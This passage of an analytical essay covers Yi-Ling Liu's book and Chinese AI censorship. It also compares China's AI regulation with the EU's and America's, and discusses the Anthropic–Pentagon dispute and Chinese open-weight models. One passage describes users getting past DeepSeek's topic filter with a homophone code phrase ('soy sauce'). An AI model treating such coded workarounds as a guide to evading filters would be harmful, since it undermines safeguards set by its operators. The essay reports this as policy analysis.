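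Reporters Without Borders found less variation when it tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. DeepSeek refused most often, while the other two gave longer and sometimes misleading answers. Switching to English, French or Japanese made almost no difference. Neither group measured refusal rates as Pan and Xu did, and the companies have since released newer models. These tests are therefore better evidence of how the controls work than of how often users encounter them today.

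Some of the control remains outside the apps. *Guided Intelligence*, a later China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested models from ten companies, including some built on top of Chinese models. None was completely free of official "information guidance", the party's practice of shaping what people learn as well as withholding things from them. The report also says that versions of DeepSeek altered by developers to prevent refusals still gave guided answers. A lack of refusals is therefore a poor test of whether a model has escaped state influence.

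### How much to censor

Heavy censorship could hold back the industry that the government is trying to build. In the Wall Street Journal report *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, Woo (2025) cited people familiar with the government's thinking who said the authorities don't want to regulate too much, for fear of falling behind the United States. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) summarised the report as a debate among officials. That may be right, but unnamed people describing a general reluctance are thin evidence of a debate. The safety standard's limit on unnecessary refusals is firmer evidence that officials want chatbots to stay useful.

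Woo also reports that the authorities removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content in a three-month campaign. This number covers whatever officials considered illegal or harmful, so it doesn't measure political censorship or the censorship of chatbots.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, offers an explanation for the swings that Liu calls fang and shou. When China's leaders feel technologically vulnerable, they use technology for growth, and when they feel strong, they tighten ideological control. By 2025 they had reasons to do both, because DeepSeek had restored their confidence in Chinese AI while the economy remained weak. Liu's "micro-openings around AI" would make sense in that situation.

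### Room for dissent

In the ChinaTalk conversation, Wang asked Liu whether the dance could continue in the age of AI. Liu said she was torn. People often use a new technology in unexpected ways early on, which makes room for dissent. But she doubts AI will do the same, because power is concentrated in a few platforms.

The controls on chatbots support her reasoning. Weibo needed shifts of young men to find and remove posts one at a time, whereas a chatbot company can change a keyword list and affect every user's answers at once. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a partial exception. The China Media Project notes that developers can't update a copy on someone else's computer, so new keywords never reach it. But that copy also has no information about events after its training, so it is little help during a protest.

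Liu is pessimistic, but she finds some hope in the ingenuity of ordinary people. Her example is "vibe coding", making software by describing it to an AI, which might let people build things that those in power haven't anticipated. She told The Wire China that this was only "a small silver lining".

The Jiangyou test is a more direct example. Chinese internet users had been calling the city "soy sauce", which sounds the same in Mandarin. DeepSeek refused to discuss the "soy sauce bullying incident", but Ernie and Kimi understood the phrase and gave some information. Chinese feminists had used the same trick to disguise #MeToo on social media as "rice bunny", pronounced *mi tu*.

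A coded hashtag, however, helps strangers find one another, while a coded question to a chatbot only gets one person an answer. Wang worried in the ChinaTalk conversation that people will tell an AI in private the grievances they once aired in public. Liu found this bleak and said that people who aren't connected to each other are easier to control. If the state mainly aims to stop people from organising, as she believes, a chatbot that occasionally reveals a forbidden fact threatens it much less than Weibo did in 2011.

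## China's approach compared with America's and Europe's

In her interview with The Wire China, Liu contrasted an American "free for all" with Chinese regulators who have real tools. She also said that in both countries, political leaders and technology bosses work together for their own ends, and the people who use the technology have little say in it.

The two claims can both be true, since one is about rules and the other about power, but they fit awkwardly because companies that can do whatever they want shouldn't need to flatter a president. Liu emphasizes the similarities between the two countries more because, she explained, people in AI concentrate on the differences and she is drawn to what gets less attention. That is a good reason for choosing a subject, but it makes her emphasis a poor measure of how alike the countries are.

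### Three ways to regulate AI

China has no single AI law, and its agencies write separate rules for each technology that worries them. This approach is quick enough that the Interim Measures took effect less than nine months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It is also untidy, since chatbots require two separate filings.

The European Union chose one broad law, the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The act sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few, such as social scoring and manipulation likely to cause serious harm. Companies that sell AI for "high-risk" purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, must first assess and document their systems. Makers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and makers of the most powerful ones must also test for serious risks. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, more than four years after the European Commission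 proposed the law in April 2021. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, then due in August 2026, by up to 16 months.

Liu's contrast leaves out Europe, which shows that a government can regulate AI companies heavily without telling their chatbots what to say about politics. The AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but European regulators have no equivalent of China's core socialist values to enforce.

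"Free for all" describes the federal government better than the American states. Congress has not passed a general AI law. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But California had already passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. The law had been in force for six weeks when Liu's interview appeared.

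SB 53 is light by Chinese standards, because each company writes its own plan and no official has to approve a model before launch. Liu's contrast is accurate if narrowed to the claim that American companies, unlike Chinese ones, can launch a chatbot first and deal with regulators or lawsuits afterwards.

### Rules for AI companions

Chinese AI rules also cover much more than political speech. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, companies could not design a companion to replace a user's social life or make the user addicted. They would need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child, and they could not sell an elderly person a simulation of a relative. A service with a million registered users, or 100,000 monthly active users, would need a security assessment.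 These details may have changed since the draft was published.

Liu has almost the same worry. At the Asia Society, according to China Books Review, she said she had just learned the term "attachment hacked", for what companion bots do when they exploit people's need for attachment to keep them dependent. She told The Wire China that social media had done this to people's attention and AI was now doing it to their relationships. The companion rules would have illustrated her contrast better than the registry, because they address something that troubles her in both countries.

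The contrast with America is limited, because California regulated companion chatbots before China did. Its law, SB 243, was signed in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

| | China's draft rules | California's SB 243 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reminders to take a break | Every user, after two hours of continuous use | Users the company knows are minors, at least every three hours |
| Talk of suicide | A person takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company must have a protocol that includes referral to a crisis service |
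| Politics | Training data must reflect core socialist values | No requirement |
| Enforcement | Government regulators | Injured users can sue |

The Chinese draft protects users more actively but gives them somewhat less privacy. It calls for companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, which they can only do by analysing intimate conversations. The draft also directs companies to protect privacy while they do this. Still, Liu considers guarding one's private life from the state an important part of the dance today, and a lonely person's chat history is very revealing, and the company that holds it answers to the CAC.

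### "Remarkably alike"

Liu's case for convergence starts with disappointment in the internet as a whole. She told ChinaTalk that several events had damaged the belief in technology as a liberating force. The 2008 financial crisis discredited Western liberalisation, and the failure of the Arab Spring showed governments that digital tools could serve repression. Edward Snowden exposed American mass surveillance in 2013, and the votes for Trump and Brexit in 2016 convinced many people that social media could be used to manipulate democracies. China tightened its controls during the same years, and Liu concluded that the two internets now "look remarkably alike".

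Chinese technology companies have long depended on the Communist Party's goodwill. Liu told KQED she was shocked when the leaders of Meta, Apple and OpenAI began to use the Trump administration's language after Trump's inauguration in 2025, because she associated that behaviour with China. She also found it eerie that American border officers were searching travellers' phones and social media accounts, which she knew as a Chinese practice. In October 2026, Jacobin reported her view that the contrast between a "free" American internet and an "authoritarian" Chinese one is getting harder to sustain.

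*Lessons from China’s Delicate Dance of Censorship and Expression*, The New Republic's review of Liu's book, gives more American examples than she does. The Trump administration approved the sale of Paramount, which owns CBS, only after the company paid Trump $16 million to settle a lawsuit over the news programme 60 Minutes. Law firms under threat from the White House pledged nearly $1 billion in free legal work. ABC suspended the talk show host Jimmy Kimmel after a joke that offended the president. Liu uses a similar case in Literary Hub's *Yi-Ling Liu on Internet Censorship in China and the U.S*, where she asks how people should respond when a media company drops a host for fear of political backlash.

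Most of this evidence is about broadcasters, lawyers and universities, though, and little is about AI. The closest American parallel to China's content rules is Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, which gives officials some influence over how companies train them. But the order covers only government purchases, so a company that ignores it loses federal business but can still sell to everyone else.

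The main problem with the convergence claim is that American officials put pressure on particular companies, and those companies can resist. ABC put Kimmel back on the air within a week. Four law firms sued instead of making a deal, and in 2025 federal judges struck down the orders against all four. In China, by contrast, a comedian's quip about the army led to a multimillion-dollar fine for the company that had booked him, as The New Republic also recounts, and had a chilling effect on the whole comedy scene. Chinese law also requires every public chatbot to censor, whether or not its maker has ever offended anyone.

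The New Republic grants that the First Amendment still protects Americans and that the US has no central firewall, but argues that the methods "rhyme". The host of the KQED interview was more cautious. TikTok users suspected the new American owners of hiding videos about immigration raids, but she said the situation wasn't a one-to-one equivalent of Chinese censorship. Users' suspicions are weak evidence, because nobody can tell from a feed why a video is missing.

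Liu accepts more of this objection than her phrase "remarkably alike" suggests. An audience member at the Asia Society asked whether the Chinese internet might in some ways be freer than the American one. "I want to say no," she replied, according to China Books Review. She called the Chinese internet "very unfree in a lot of different ways" but said its users have the advantage of knowing about their shackles. She thinks Americans wrongly assume they have none. This version of her argument is much easier to defend, because American users can be less free than they believe even if the two systems are far apart.

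Another reviewer, Rebecca Liu (2026), goes further than Yi-Ling Liu in *Why We Misunderstand the Chinese Internet*, a review for The Nation. The review compares an overworked censor in Tianjin, deleting mentions of a government scandal, with one in San Francisco who follows the whims of a billionaire. The comparison works as a comment on who controls the platforms, but it omits that the San Francisco moderator's employer can change its policy without asking the state, and that a user who dislikes the policy can switch to a rival with different rules.

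### Harvested by the future

Liu's convergence claim is also about how ordinary people feel. In the passages of her New York Times essay that NextDraft quotes, she writes that the technological future is arriving at dizzying speed in both countries but that its promise "is not shared by all". As evidence, she cites parallel memes. Silicon Valley's elite call themselves "high agency" and everyone else a "permanent underclass", while Chinese workers call themselves corporate cattle and overtime dogs. People in both countries who feel left behind by AI identify with the "NPC", or non-player character, a background figure in a video game.

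She had made the same point to The Wire China, saying that the people building AI in Beijing's technology district and in Silicon Valley are excited and feel in control, while those outside have no idea how algorithms will shape their lives and no choice about taking part.

Opinion polls seem to contradict Liu's view that the Chinese and American publics share a mood about AI. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans.

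But the poll measured views on benefit and harm, and Liu is writing about control. A worker can believe AI will make the country richer and still feel that nobody asked for his opinion. Asterisk adds that optimism and fear can look the same from outside among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, because someone afraid of being left behind may adopt a new technology as eagerly as someone who loves it. The poll therefore doesn't refute Liu, but it does suggest that "shared feeling" is too simple a description.

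Memes can't settle the question either, because they show that a feeling exists but not how many people have it. Rebecca Liu raises a similar doubt about the book, whose subjects are mostly young, educated and progressive. She wonders whether reading it to understand China is like studying the United States through the leaders of the Democratic Socialists of America.

Americans and Chinese people also differ in how they can act on the feeling. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* finds that people in both countries connect AI to the power structures behind it, but notes that the politics of AI works differently in a rowdy democracy. Americans who resent AI companies can campaign against them and vote for candidates who promise to restrain them. A Chinese worker who tried to organise a similar campaign would face the kind of control that Liu says the state cares about most.

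### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between the US military and Anthropic, the American maker of the chatbot Claude, is the clearest test of both claims. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

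The designation supports Liu's case for convergence. A government used a label meant for security threats to punish an AI company that tried to limit what the state could do with its product. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could apply to any developer that keeps some control over a model after selling it.

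The same case also supports the objection. Anthropic publicly refused the government, took it to court and stayed in business. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Liu told ChinaTalk that "basically all of Silicon Valley" was kowtowing to Trump. Anthropic was a prominent exception. It is hard to imagine a Chinese developer suing the People's Liberation Army over contract terms and winning even one ruling.

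The dispute is also about what the state may do with AI rather than what a chatbot may tell the public, so it isn't evidence that America is adopting Chinese-style censorship. On the Made in China Journal podcast, Afra Wang said the military was using Claude to sort and interpret more raw files than it could ever hire people to read. She drew on the political scientist Henry Farrell, who regards AI as a bureaucratic technology that amplifies whatever institution uses it. If he is right, two governments could come to depend on AI in similar ways but use it for very different purposes.

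The case counts most against the phrase "free for all". The US government has powerful tools for disciplining an AI company but few general rules about when it will use them. This may explain how Liu's two claims fit together. Where there are few rules, a company's treatment depends more on whether officials like it, so its executives have more reason to flatter them.

### Who exports authoritarianism?

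Liu called it hypocritical, and probably the wrong framing, to say that Beijing is "exporting authoritarianism", as Western critics often do when companies such as Huawei sell surveillance equipment abroad. She told Yangyang Cheng on the Made in China Journal podcast that companies that make surveillance and military technology are after profit and will sell wherever they can. American firms did so when they helped build the Great Firewall, which the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu described as made of "American bricks". Liu added that they haven't stopped, citing an Associated Press investigation by Dake Kang into American technology that China still uses to control its citizens.

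Her argument works well for hardware. A filter blocks whatever its owner sets it to block, so the Chinese police decided what to use Cisco's equipment for. A language model is different because its maker's choices are already built in when others start using it.

In *Guided Intelligence*, the China Media Project report on Chinese models, Colville and colleagues found that developers who built on these models "struggled to remove" the official guidance in them. The developers wanted a cheap and capable model, and Chinese open-weight models were both. In the first half of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen family was the basis for 39% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. In a survey of 292 European AI users, 87% said they would be willing to use a Chinese model.

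The licences don't oblige a company to reveal which model its product is built on. Colville and colleagues therefore warn that Europeans could absorb Chinese government narratives from a chatbot without knowing where the chatbot came from, which they consider a gap in the EU's AI Act. The Act is a single, broad law, but it covers the content of answers much less than China's piecemeal rules, which regulate it directly.

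The report has weaknesses as evidence. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence, funded it, although the authors are responsible for the conclusions. It is also a qualitative study that looked for known propaganda tactics. It can therefore show that guidance remains in these models but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it, and a developer who uses Qwen to write code may never do so.

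Even so, it exposes a gap in Liu's answer. Even if Alibaba releases Qwen purely for commercial reasons, it can still spread the party's views, because Chinese rules shaped the model before it left the country. The motive isn't purely commercial either. Colville and colleagues point out that the State Council's 2017 AI plan promised to help Chinese technology companies expand abroad, and that Chinese officials see AI as a way to influence how the world talks about China.

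Some of their other examples fit Liu's framing better. They cite cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates where local developers adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or to promote narrower definitions of those rights. The demand for control in these cases came partly from the buyer, as it did when China bought from Cisco.

Chinese technology is spreading, and Liu told The Wire China that people everywhere would have to learn to navigate the Chinese web, citing the use of Qwen by Airbnb's chief executive. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called the adoption of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Their proposal is far narrower than China's block on ChatGPT, since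 private companies could still use the models for other work.
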